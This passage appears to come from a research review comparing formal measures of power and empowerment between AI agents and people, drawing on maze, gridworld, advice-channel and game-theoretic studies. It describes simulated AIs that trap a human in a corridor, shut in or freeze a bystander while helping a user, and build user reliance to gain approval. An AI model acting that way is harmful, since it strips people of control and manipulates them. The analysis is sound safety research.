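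A reader asked how the definition would apply to chess, where a strong position lets a player respond to whatever the opponent does. The researchers admitted that it offered little useful insight there. Their method could represent only a human playing a superintelligent AI, which they called highly distorted compared with a game between equals. Holding the opponent's policy fixed also removes much of the reason to value flexible responses, since a player who knows the whole policy needs only responses to the moves it will produce.

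### When the agents can block each other

In the last post of the series, the two agents move around a maze with 31 open cells, again with independent rewards. Harris and simonsdsuo first let them share a cell, which gives 961 joint states, and then forbade it, which leaves 930. Under the second rule, an agent standing in a corridor blocks the other.

| Correlation between the POWER scores | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
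|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Preventing the agents from sharing a cell made the correlation less negative for short-sighted agents, because both then lost POWER when they were next to each other. In one pair of states, the human stands in the same place while the AI is either beside her in a corridor or further away at a junction. When the agents could share a cell, her POWER was 0.680 with the AI in the corridor and 0.653 with it at the junction, where it had more options. When they could not, the figures were 0.640 and 0.651, so she was better off with the AI further away. The scores show only that both agents do worse, on average over their goals, when they are close together, although the researchers describe them as collaborating to avoid each other. With a particular pair of goals, one agent might still want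 to be near the other.

For far-sighted agents, blocking made the correlation more negative. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in the dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right and the AI was two steps from being able to shut her in. Her POWER was much lower there than elsewhere. Presumably the AI gains because it can either hold her in the corridor or let her out, which gives it more control over the joint state. The AI's score thus includes its ability to move a person or stop her moving. The effect emerged fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above 0.9.

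Part of this result would hold even if the human could adapt. Once the AI blocks the mouth of the corridor, she cannot get out, whatever her policy. But she learned her policy with an AI that moved at random and so had no tendency to trap her. A human who had encountered the trained AI might stay out of the corridor or leave as the AI approached, which would give it fewer chances to trap her.

There is some evidence that the human's training matters. In early tests, humans who had trained with a deterministic AI tended to be easier to exploit than humans who had trained with a random one, though the researchers do not report figures for these tests. They say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples and call for a more systematic study of how robust the negative correlation is.

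### An assistant, a user and a bystander

Yang and colleagues study a case in which nobody intends to compete. An assistant tries to increase one person's control of her surroundings while a second person, the bystander, pursues his own goal. The assistant knows neither person's goal. Each person receives a reward for reaching a target, and in some grids must first fetch a key. Both can stand on the target at once, so one can succeed without the other failing.

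In the revised version, an assistant's policy π_A disempowers the bystander relative to a reference assistant's policy π_ref if

J_B(π_A) < J_B(π_ref)

where J_B is the bystander's empowerment over time, with later steps discounted. The comparison matters because a bystander could have little empowerment simply because he started in a cramped corner. The reference in the original experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

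The assistant trained with one of four objectives. Each scores the user's possible futures in a different way and assumes that she moves at random:

| Objective | What the assistant tries to increase |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | Information between the user's actions and where she ends up |
| AvE proxy | Variance of the states she ends up in |
| Discrete choice | Number of different states she can end up in |
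| Entropic choice | Uncertainty about which state she ends up in |

The experiments tested all four objectives in four example grids that gave the assistant different abilities. The assistant disempowered the bystander under every objective in every grid, and every effect was statistically significant.

| What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk around, pushing and pulling boxes | It freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which shut the bystander in |
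| Walk around, only pushing boxes | It helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box without being in the grid | It still disempowered the bystander |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze him more and more often as training went on |

In the first grid, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective did not reward doing so. Freezing the bystander probably raises the user's score because people cannot walk through each other, so he interferes less with where she ends up when he stands still. The assistant was not told to immobilise him, but it learned to reduce the noise his movements added to the user's surroundings.

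Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the targets. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96 per cent), including versions where the two people had different targets. In the four exceptions, the target was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there. Across the objectives and capabilities in the revised version, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of cases.

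These percentages do not measure how often the effect would occur in ordinary homes or hospitals. The researchers designed the original layouts by hand and say the effect needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time. The revised version can also generate layouts at random, but it always starts the user where boxes can trap her and places the other boxes away from the bystander's route. The wide range of percentages suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the assistant's objective and abilities.

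They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. They call this joint empowerment, but van der Heiden and colleagues use that term for a single capacity calculated from everyone's actions together. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased his empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. His reward rose, but the user's was significantly lower than with an assistant that served only her. In one layout that the revised version examines more closely, both people were still better off than with an assistant that acted at random.

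### Two fixed models of the same people

These experiments fix human behaviour in two ways. While the assistant trains, the user and the bystander follow A*, a standard algorithm that finds a shortest route to a target. Yang and colleagues call these simulated humans adaptive, presumably because they can take another route when a box is in the way. But their policies never change, and they do not learn what the assistant tends to do.

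The empowerment calculation uses a different model. In the revised version's algorithm, a person takes one chosen action while everyone else acts at random, and then everyone acts at random until the horizon. The score is how much information the first action gives about where that person ends up, with each first action equally likely. Yang and colleagues chose random movement because the assistant does not know how the user will behave. The result is a lower bound on the capacity. They call it a lower bound on the information under the user's actual policy, but that is not generally true, because that information is zero if she always takes the same action in a given state.

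Because everyone moves at random in the calculation, a person's score in a given state depends on the layout and everyone's position, not on anyone's actual habits. A box in the hallway lowers the bystander's score however clever he is. If an assistant reliably held a door open for him, its reliability would not raise his score, because in the calculation the assistant moves at random and soon leaves the door.

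The bystander's fixed policy affects which states come up. A bystander who had learned that the assistant blocks hallways might leave earlier, and the assistant could then push the box without trapping him. The 96 per cent figure depends on his never learning this. But once the assistant has blocked the hallway, no policy of his could clear it, because neither person can move boxes. He also cannot act during the four steps for which he is frozen, whatever his policy.

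### Losing influence without losing places to go

A blocked hallway reduces both the number of places the bystander can reach and his influence over where he ends up. Yang and colleagues point out that he can also lose influence while every place stays reachable, as the person on the conveyor did. Their proof that an assistant can disempower him uses "local tradeoff actions", which raise the user's long-run empowerment by at least some amount and lower the bystander's by at least δ_B. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant, by a total of η, and everything else that differs between them gives the bystander back at most ε, then he loses overall whenever

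η × δ_B > ε

The proof simply assumes that the losses outweigh the gains and concludes that there is a net loss. But it shows which quantities an experimenter needs to measure, and it does not require any place to become unreachable. Yang and colleagues treat closing a bottleneck, which does put places out of reach, as a special case.

The bystander's influence can fall even when he can still reach the same places. Suppose he is at one end of a short hallway and can either walk through it or stay where he is. Normally each choice works every time, so he has 1 bit of influence over where he ends up. Now suppose the assistant keeps crossing the hallway to fetch things for the user and is in his way half the time, so that his attempts to walk through succeed with probability 0.5. He can still end up at either end, so the number of reachable places is still two. But if both actions are equally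 likely, the information between his action and his location falls to 0.31 bits, because when he is still at the near end, he may have either chosen to stay or tried to walk through and failed.

### What adaptive people might change

In the experiments on POWER, if the human could relearn her policies while the AI's stayed the same, she would do at least as well by her own goals as before. Her reported POWER therefore underestimates what she could achieve against that AI, at least until it relearned in turn. The AI's POWER could rise or fall, because a human pursuing her own goals might help or hinder the AI.

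Studies with real people have found that adaptation can reduce a robot's influence. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested a common game-theoretic method for choosing robot actions that steer human behaviour, as when an autonomous car's speed affects how someone drives nearby. The method became less effective as the same person and robot kept interacting. Robots that deliberately made their actions harder to anticipate kept their influence better. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports a similar decline in online and in-person studies, where methods that assumed a fixed human response worked for a handful of interactions and then failed as people adapted. A score that treated people as part of the environment, based on the first few interactions, would have overestimated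 how much influence these robots kept.

Yang and colleagues leave adaptive bystanders to future work. Adaptation might help the bystander in their grids, for example if he learned to keep out of the hallway. It could also make the user more dependent on the assistant, if she learned to wait for it to free her instead of looking for her own way out.

Oberman's model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* shows how adaptation could increase an AI's power. The fraction of advice that the person follows, ε, changes from one round to the next:

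ε_next = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. (These symbols have different meanings in the bystander proof.) In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful one that does. The person approves more of an adviser she already relies on. Building reliance therefore gives up some approval now for more later, and it increases the adviser's total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough.

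In Oberman's numerical example, each reliance-building message lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 and closes 1 per cent of the gap between the person's present reliance and complete reliance. Reliance does not fade, and the adviser's discount factor is 0.95. If reliance returns to zero after every session, the adviser's best policy never builds it when sessions last 15 rounds, but does when they last 16. With no resets, the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows about 47 per cent of its advice, and then stops because the benefit of further messages would not outweigh the lost approval.

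The person's reliance changes by a fixed rule, so a modeller could represent her exactly as part of the environment by adding ε to the state. A modeller who instead measured ε once, at launch, and held it fixed would conclude that the adviser had no power over her. Yet after 64 rounds, the value she could guarantee herself in each round would have fallen from 1 to about 0.53.

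## Which measures keep people in the model as agents?

Several researchers have defined power in models where people keep their own actions, and sometimes their goals. Guaranteed power does this by covering every policy a person could follow, and transfer empowerment does it by treating a person's action as an outcome the AI can influence. Other measures start from people's goals, or from how several agents interfere with one another. Most of them still hold someone's behaviour fixed at some step of the calculation, and how much of people's agency they capture depends on which step that is.

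### POWER for every player

Stavrianos, working with Turner, defines POWER for a game in which everyone acts once, at the same moment. Each player first learns their own goal, which comes from a known distribution. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action given one's goal, and a strategy profile, σ, lists one strategy for each player. Player i's POWER is the most that i could expect for each possible goal if everyone else kept to the profile, averaged over those goals:

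POWER_i(σ) = E over i's goals of max over a_i of E[R_i | a_i, the others follow σ]

Stavrianos gives the example of a team project. Your POWER is highest if your teammates do whatever you ask and lowest if they sabotage whatever you want. If they pursue goals of their own, it is somewhere in between.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Stavrianos proves that in such a game

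Σ over i of POWER_i(σ) ≥ c

with equality exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. For any goal, a player's best action earns at least as much as the player's actual strategy does. Each player's POWER is therefore at least the reward that player actually expects, and these expected rewards add up to c. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if nobody could do better by changing their own action, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

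Matching pennies is a simple check. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 to the second if they differ. The total payoff, c, is therefore 0.

| Strategies | First player's POWER | Second player's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First always shows heads, second tosses the coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
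| Both toss the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both players always show heads, the first can win by staying with heads and the second by switching to tails. Both have the power to win, although only one of them can win a given round. Stavrianos makes the same point about a chess game between two beginners, either of whom could easily win by playing optimally. The table also shows that a player's own strategy has no effect on that player's POWER, so becoming less predictable only reduces the opponent's.

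The same calculation applies to the robot example if the AI receives 1 when the robot meets the person and she receives 1 when it does not, so that c is 1. If she keeps her habit of going to room A nine times in ten and the AI always sends the robot there, the AI's POWER is 0.9. Hers is 1, because she could always avoid the robot by going to room B. If both choose a room by tossing a coin, each has POWER of 0.5.

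The AI's 0.9 is the same as its folded score, because the definition fixes her strategy when it scores the AI. The definition also gives her a score. The two scores add up to 1.9 instead of 1, which shows that at least one side could do better by changing strategy, so the AI's 0.9 may not last. At equilibrium, the scores in this example equal what each side can guarantee.

Turner first considered a worst-case definition, in which everyone else works against whatever goal the player has. He dropped it because he came to see the other players' strategies as the player's situation, much as the current state is the agent's situation in an MDP. A commenter objected that the modeller then has to find out what those strategies are. Assuming a Nash equilibrium narrows the possibilities, but a game can have several equilibria.

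The theorem covers only games of pure conflict. Stavrianos suspects that if all players have identical rewards, the sum of their POWER equals the sum of their best possible scores. This cannot be true of every strategy profile. Suppose two people meeting in a corridor each receive 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. If each chooses a side by coin toss, each has POWER of 0.5, although both would have 1 if they had agreed on a side. Tossing coins is a Nash equilibrium here, so shared goals do not guarantee high scores even at equilibrium.

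The definition also covers only a single choice, so nobody has time to adapt. Harris and simonsdsuo's related definition covers many steps, but it scores the human by her old policy instead of her best response.

Turner later added a warning to the copy of Stavrianos's post on his own website. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, because a reward signal in training often works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the AI. The theorem still holds, but applying it to a trained AI would require other evidence of the AI's goals.

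### Empowerment for several agents

Empowerment involves no goals, so extending it to several agents mainly requires deciding how to treat the other agents' actions. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) distinguishes two ways agents affect each other's empowerment. They can interfere with each other by acting on the same part of the world at the same time. They can also share control of the state by moving the world into situations where one of them has more or fewer options.

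Two of his examples concern shared control. In the first, two agents stand outside a bathroom that fits only one. While the bathroom is empty, each agent can stay outside or go in, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. Once one agent goes in, it still has 1 bit, because it can stay or leave, but the other has none. An agent that maximises its own empowerment should go in and stay in, since it then keeps its 1 bit whatever the other does.

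The second example replaces the bathroom with a well that an agent cannot leave without help. An agent inside the well has no empowerment, while the one outside has 1 bit because it can choose whether to help. Both do best if nobody climbs in, but once one is in the well, the other gains nothing by rescuing it. By this measure, an AI that can free a trapped person has as much empowerment while she is trapped as it would after freeing her.

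Three years earlier, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, had placed two agents on an eight-by-eight grid with connected edges. The agents could not overlap, so each sometimes blocked the other's way. Each sensed its own position and up to six bits of the other's, but chose its actions without knowing either position. As long as the agents could collide, empowerment rose with the amount of information they had about each other. It also rose with their body size up to a point, then fell when they blocked each other most of the time. The researchers concluded that empowerment could be a natural drive towards collective behaviour.

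A simpler experiment in Capdepuy's thesis suggests that a second agent can increase empowerment just by serving as a landmark. One agent moves along a loop of six cells while a second agent stands still. If the first agent is alone and does not know where it starts, its empowerment is zero, because any step from an unknown cell leads to another unknown cell. With the second agent present, repeated steps to the left end beside it, so the first agent's actions affect where it is likely to end up. If the first agent can see the whole loop, the second agent is only an obstacle, and average one-step empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1.35. A wall would have the same effects, so the gain in the grid experiment is not good evidence that the agents benefit from each other as agents.

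Capdepuy and colleagues also put 1,000 agents on a larger grid, where each moved towards the situations that had given the most empowerment so far. The statistics that guided the agents changed as their behaviour changed. The agents formed dense clusters, sometimes surrounded by a ring of other agents, and these lasted for a while before other structures replaced them. Capdepuy reports in his thesis that this selfish behaviour generally did not give the agents high empowerment.

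Interference can make the agents' separate scores misleading. Suppose a stairwell light has a switch at each end, and the light is on when the two switches are in different positions. If the person sets her switch at random, the AI's setting doesn't change the odds that the light is on, so the AI has no empowerment over it. Likewise, she has none if the AI sets its switch at random. Together they have 1 bit, because they can turn the light on or off by coordinating. Scoring each agent with the other folded into the environment would give two zeros and leave out this joint control.

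To study conflict, Capdepuy treated empowerment as each agent's payoff in a game. The world has two states, and each agent has more control in one of them. In the state that favours the first agent, the second picks the action most likely to end that state, which also makes the first agent's control less reliable. At the Nash equilibrium, each has about 0.06 bits of empowerment. Each could have about 0.15 bits if neither interfered in the state that favours the other. At this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a response to the other's whole strategy, and a folded measure cannot represent that response. When Capdepuy gave both agents the same favourable state, he found four equilibria, with 0.16, 0.23, 0.44 and 0.50 bits per agent, so a single score again depends on the choice of equilibrium.

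*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* applies the idea to continuous movement. It uses an interference channel, in which the other agents' actions are noise, as when radio signals overlap. When an agent controls a single quantity, such as its heading, and the effects are roughly linear, its empowerment is

½ log₂(1 + own effect / (sensor noise + others' effects))

where each effect is a variance. If an agent's own effect is 3 and the sensor noise is 1, it has 1 bit. If other agents' movements add 2 to the noise, it has half a bit.

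In general, each agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among its possible movements. The best division favours movements whose effects stand out from the noise, and the noise depends on how the other agents divide their effort. The method updates each agent's division in turn, as a best response to the others', until none of them changes and the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium.

This equilibrium concerns only the random movements, by all the agents, that the method uses to score a state. When an agent actually chooses an action, it assumes that all the others will do nothing and picks the action that leads to its highest empowerment.

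In one simulation, two pendulums each turn on their own hinge, and an elastic tendon joins their tips. Each pendulum senses only its own angle. If one is much stronger, it tends to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon holds the weaker one back. If they have similar strength, both can get upright, though each then generally has less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would. If the right-hand pendulum maximises the left-hand one's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand one can get upright even when it is too weak to do so alone.

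The stronger pendulum's score includes no reward for holding the other down, so its dominance is a side effect, like the harm that Yang and colleagues' assistant did to a bystander. The simulation shows that mutual interference is enough to produce dominance between unequal agents. It cannot show how a person would respond to being dominated, because the weaker pendulum doesn't anticipate what the stronger one will do.

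The other simulation is a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. With only this tendency, the flock soon heads one way, and the agents' average empowerment falls because each has less control over its own heading. When every agent maximises its own empowerment, the flock splits into two bands that travel in opposite directions. In a variant with 100 agents, 99 maximise the empowerment of the remaining agent, the leader. The 99 line up with each other, while the leader moves against them.

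None of these agents has a goal other than its own or another agent's empowerment. The models can therefore show that one agent restricts another's movements, but not whether the restriction matters to the restricted agent.

### Which goals could a person attain?

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure people's power by the goals they could attain. A goal, g, is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is on the ground floor. Her capability for a goal is 1 if it is already true. Otherwise it is

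C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)]

where the expectation assumes that she pursues g, the AI follows its own policy, and other people follow theirs. Capability is 0 if the episode ends without the goal coming true. It is therefore the probability that she attains the goal, with a discount for delay. Her individual power adds up her capabilities over all the goals she might have:

I(s) = log₂ of Σ over g of C(s, g)^ζ

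If she can attain any of k goals with certainty, her power is log₂ k bits, the same as her empowerment. The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1 (Heitzig and Potham suggest 2), gives extra weight to reliability. Suppose one switch picks between two certain outcomes, while another picks between two coin tosses that have no outcomes in common. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. With ζ at 2, individual power is 1 bit for the first switch but 0 for the second, because four goals with capability 1/2 contribute only 1/4 each, which sums to 1, and log₂ 1 is 0.

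The AI doesn't need a belief about which goal she has, but it needs a model of how she would behave for each one. That model restores information that folding removes, namely what she could achieve if she had a different goal. Suppose the AI always chooses room A and there is no discount. In the walking world, she could still go to room B if she wanted to, so her capability is 1 for both rooms and she has 1 bit of power. On the conveyor, she would end up in room A whatever she wanted, so her capability is 1 for room A and 0 for room B, and she has 0 bits.

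This depends on what the model assumes about her. If the modeller assumes that she goes wherever the AI asks, even when she wants to be elsewhere, her capability for room B is 0 in the walking world too, and the difference between the worlds disappears. Her ability to refuse counts only if the model includes situations where she would refuse. That seems right for a measure of effective power, but a mistake about her willingness to refuse then changes the score as much as a locked door would.

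Her limitations also count. Suppose the AI offers her a menu in which each option fulfils a different goal, and she is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular one of the others. With ζ at 2, longer menus help only up to a point:

| Options on the menu | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bit |
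| 6 | 0.60 | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

An assistant that maximised a person's empowerment would keep adding options, while one that maximised her individual power would stop at about six. Allowing for mistakes can also give the AI a reason to ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, her capability is 0.89 if the AI acts on her first order and 0.96 if it waits for her to confirm once. Waiting for a second confirmation lowers her capability slightly because of the delay.

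When there are several people, Heitzig and Potham combine their scores in a way that gives priority to those with the least power:

P(s) = −log₂ of Σ over people of 2^(−ξ × I(s))

Suppose ξ is 1, and the person the AI is helping and a bystander each have 1 bit of power. If the AI takes away the bystander's only bit, no increase in the other person's power can raise the total above its original value. An AI with this objective would therefore have no reason to shut the bystander in a hallway to help the other person.

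The objective covers only people's power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI could gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making scientific discoveries that only it can understand. A modeller concerned about the AI's own power would need a separate measure.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model fixes human behaviour before the AI chooses its own policy. They tested it in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from her goal. The AI first learned a policy for the human for each goal she might have, then kept those policies fixed while it learned its own. In all five runs it fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way, which shows that the measure can lead an AI to useful behaviour even when it does not know a person's goal. But the test does not show what would happen if the human's policies could change in response to the AI's.

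In the later paper, Heitzig and Potham assume that people cannot observe the AI's policy, which is why they do not model people as best-responding to it. People can still react to the AI's past behaviour, which is part of the state, and to binding commitments about what it will do. This model fits the night worker at the loading bay, but not someone who has read how the AI works, unless the modeller adds that knowledge to the state.

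Heitzig and Potham recognise some of the risks. An AI's predictions about people can change what those people do, and a flawed learning process could produce a model that overstates people's abilities. The AI might also gain by giving people false beliefs about each other if accurate beliefs would make them cooperate less. Heitzig and Potham have not studied how people affect each other's power, which would matter if the AI strengthened one person's power over another.

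### What do outcomes reveal about a person's goal?

Empowerment measures how much a person could influence, and capability measures whether she could get what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two through goal revelation, the mutual information between her goal and the sequence of states that follows. It is the average amount an observer could learn about what she was trying to do by watching what happened. If she is equally likely to have any of four goals, it is at most 2 bits. They prove that

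B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Directed information is the information that passes from a person's actions to later states when she behaves as she actually does, averaged over her possible goals. It cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over every way she could behave. Revelation cannot exceed directed information, because her goal affects the world only through her actions.

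B is a lower limit on how much outcomes reveal about a person's goal, and it depends on her individual power. If she usually attains her goal, an observer can usually guess it from the outcome. This argument requires that no outcome satisfies two goals at once. With two equally likely goals, each of which she attains nine times in ten, B is 0.53 bits.

The inequalities do not hold in reverse, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct cases where a higher quantity is large and a lower one is zero. In the first, an assistant must choose between two ways of serving a person for three steps. It can let her flip any of seven switches unrelated to her four possible goals while blocking all of those goals, or it can freeze the switches and let her attain any of the goals.

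| What the assistant does | Her empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance that she attains her goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frees the switches and blocks the goals | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Freezes the switches and allows the goals | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the switches free, she has eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, which gives 3 bits per step. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches. Adding more switches would strengthen that preference without helping her.

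The second case shows the difference between revealing a goal and attaining it. Suppose a lift has one button for the ground floor and one for the roof. It goes to the chosen floor nine times in ten and otherwise gets stuck. An observer who sees where it stops learns where the passenger wanted to go, unless it gets stuck, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that pressing "ground" takes the passenger to the roof and pressing "roof" takes her to the ground floor, with the same chance of getting stuck. An observer who knows about the wiring can still infer her goal whenever the lift doesn't get stuck, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits, but her chance of reaching the floor she wanted has fallen from 0.9 to 0.

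Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Goal revelation stays the same when we relabel which goal leads to which outcome. But if each goal previously led either to itself or to failure, changing every label reduces all the chances of attainment to zero. Empowerment does not depend on labels either, as the example of the defiant person in the lamp model showed. They conclude that only measures of attainment can guarantee that a person keeps the power to get what she wants.

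The second case, however, assumes that she keeps pressing the button for the floor she wants. If she noticed the swap, she would press the other button, and her chance of success would return to 0.9. The proof holds her policy fixed for each goal, so it shows that an information measure cannot detect a confusing interface, not that she has lost her power permanently. The loss would last only if she could not find out about the swap or if someone kept changing the wires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention an earlier method for training assistive interfaces that relies on the assumption that people give less consistent commands when a layout is confusing. Measuring attainment avoids that assumption, but the modeller still has to predict how she would pursue each goal.

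To see how closely the measures agree in less contrived cases, they simulated 50,000 random situations, 50 in each of 1,000 environments. In each situation, a person chose once among eight actions that could lead to five outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. Her empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and B 0.274 bits. The same situation scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of the environments, and on both goal revelation and B in 41.8 per cent.

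Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare these rates to a coin flip, which somewhat understates the agreement. With 50 situations to choose from, random picks would match only 2 per cent of the time. The situation with the highest B also had higher revelation, on average, than about 96 per cent of the others in its environment. But they point out that the simulation favours agreement because it contains no irrelevant switches or swapped wires. An assistant that could create such conditions might make the measures diverge much more.

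They also derive a lower limit on goal revelation that a company could estimate from records of how people use its system. The estimate requires two averages, the share of interactions in which people get what they wanted and the number of possible goals that an interaction satisfies. Suppose there are four possible goals and each interaction satisfies one of them on average. If people get what they wanted 80 per cent of the time, outcomes reveal at least 0.96 bits about their goals. If they succeed 25 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance, the limit is 0. If they never succeed, the limit rises to 0.42 bits, because consistent failure is also informative. The company would therefore have to look at the success rate alongside the limit, and it would need to know what people wanted, which the records may not show.

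These quantities all hold the AI's policy fixed, so a low score can indicate that the AI is restricting her, but it does not measure how much the AI could restrict her under a different policy.

### How do the measures compare?

The measures that include a person's goals score either her own power or every player's ability to attain goals. None of them isolates the AI's influence over what she does. Transfer empowerment measures that influence, but without any reference to her goals. The measures also differ in whether she can adapt to the AI's past actions or to its strategy. The first requires only a detailed enough state, while the second requires an equilibrium or a worst case.

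| Measure | Whose power it scores | Her actions | Her goals | Her adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded empowerment or POWER | The AI's | Averaged out | Left out | Only to past events that the state records |
| Transfer empowerment from the AI | The AI's, over what she does | Kept as outcomes | Left out | Only to past events that the state records |
| Guaranteed power | Either side's | Kept | Left out | Unlimited, but always in opposition |
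| POWER given a strategy profile | Every player's | Kept | Kept | Her strategy can be a best response to the AI's, but stays fixed when the AI considers other actions |
| Multi-agent empowerment with others as noise | Every agent's | Kept | Left out | Included in the equilibrium that scores a state, but not when agents choose what to do |
| Individual power from attainable goals | People's | Kept | Kept | To the AI's past actions and commitments, but not to its policy |
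| Goal revelation | Hers, as far as outcomes depend on her goal | Kept | Kept | Only to past events, by a rule the modeller supplies |
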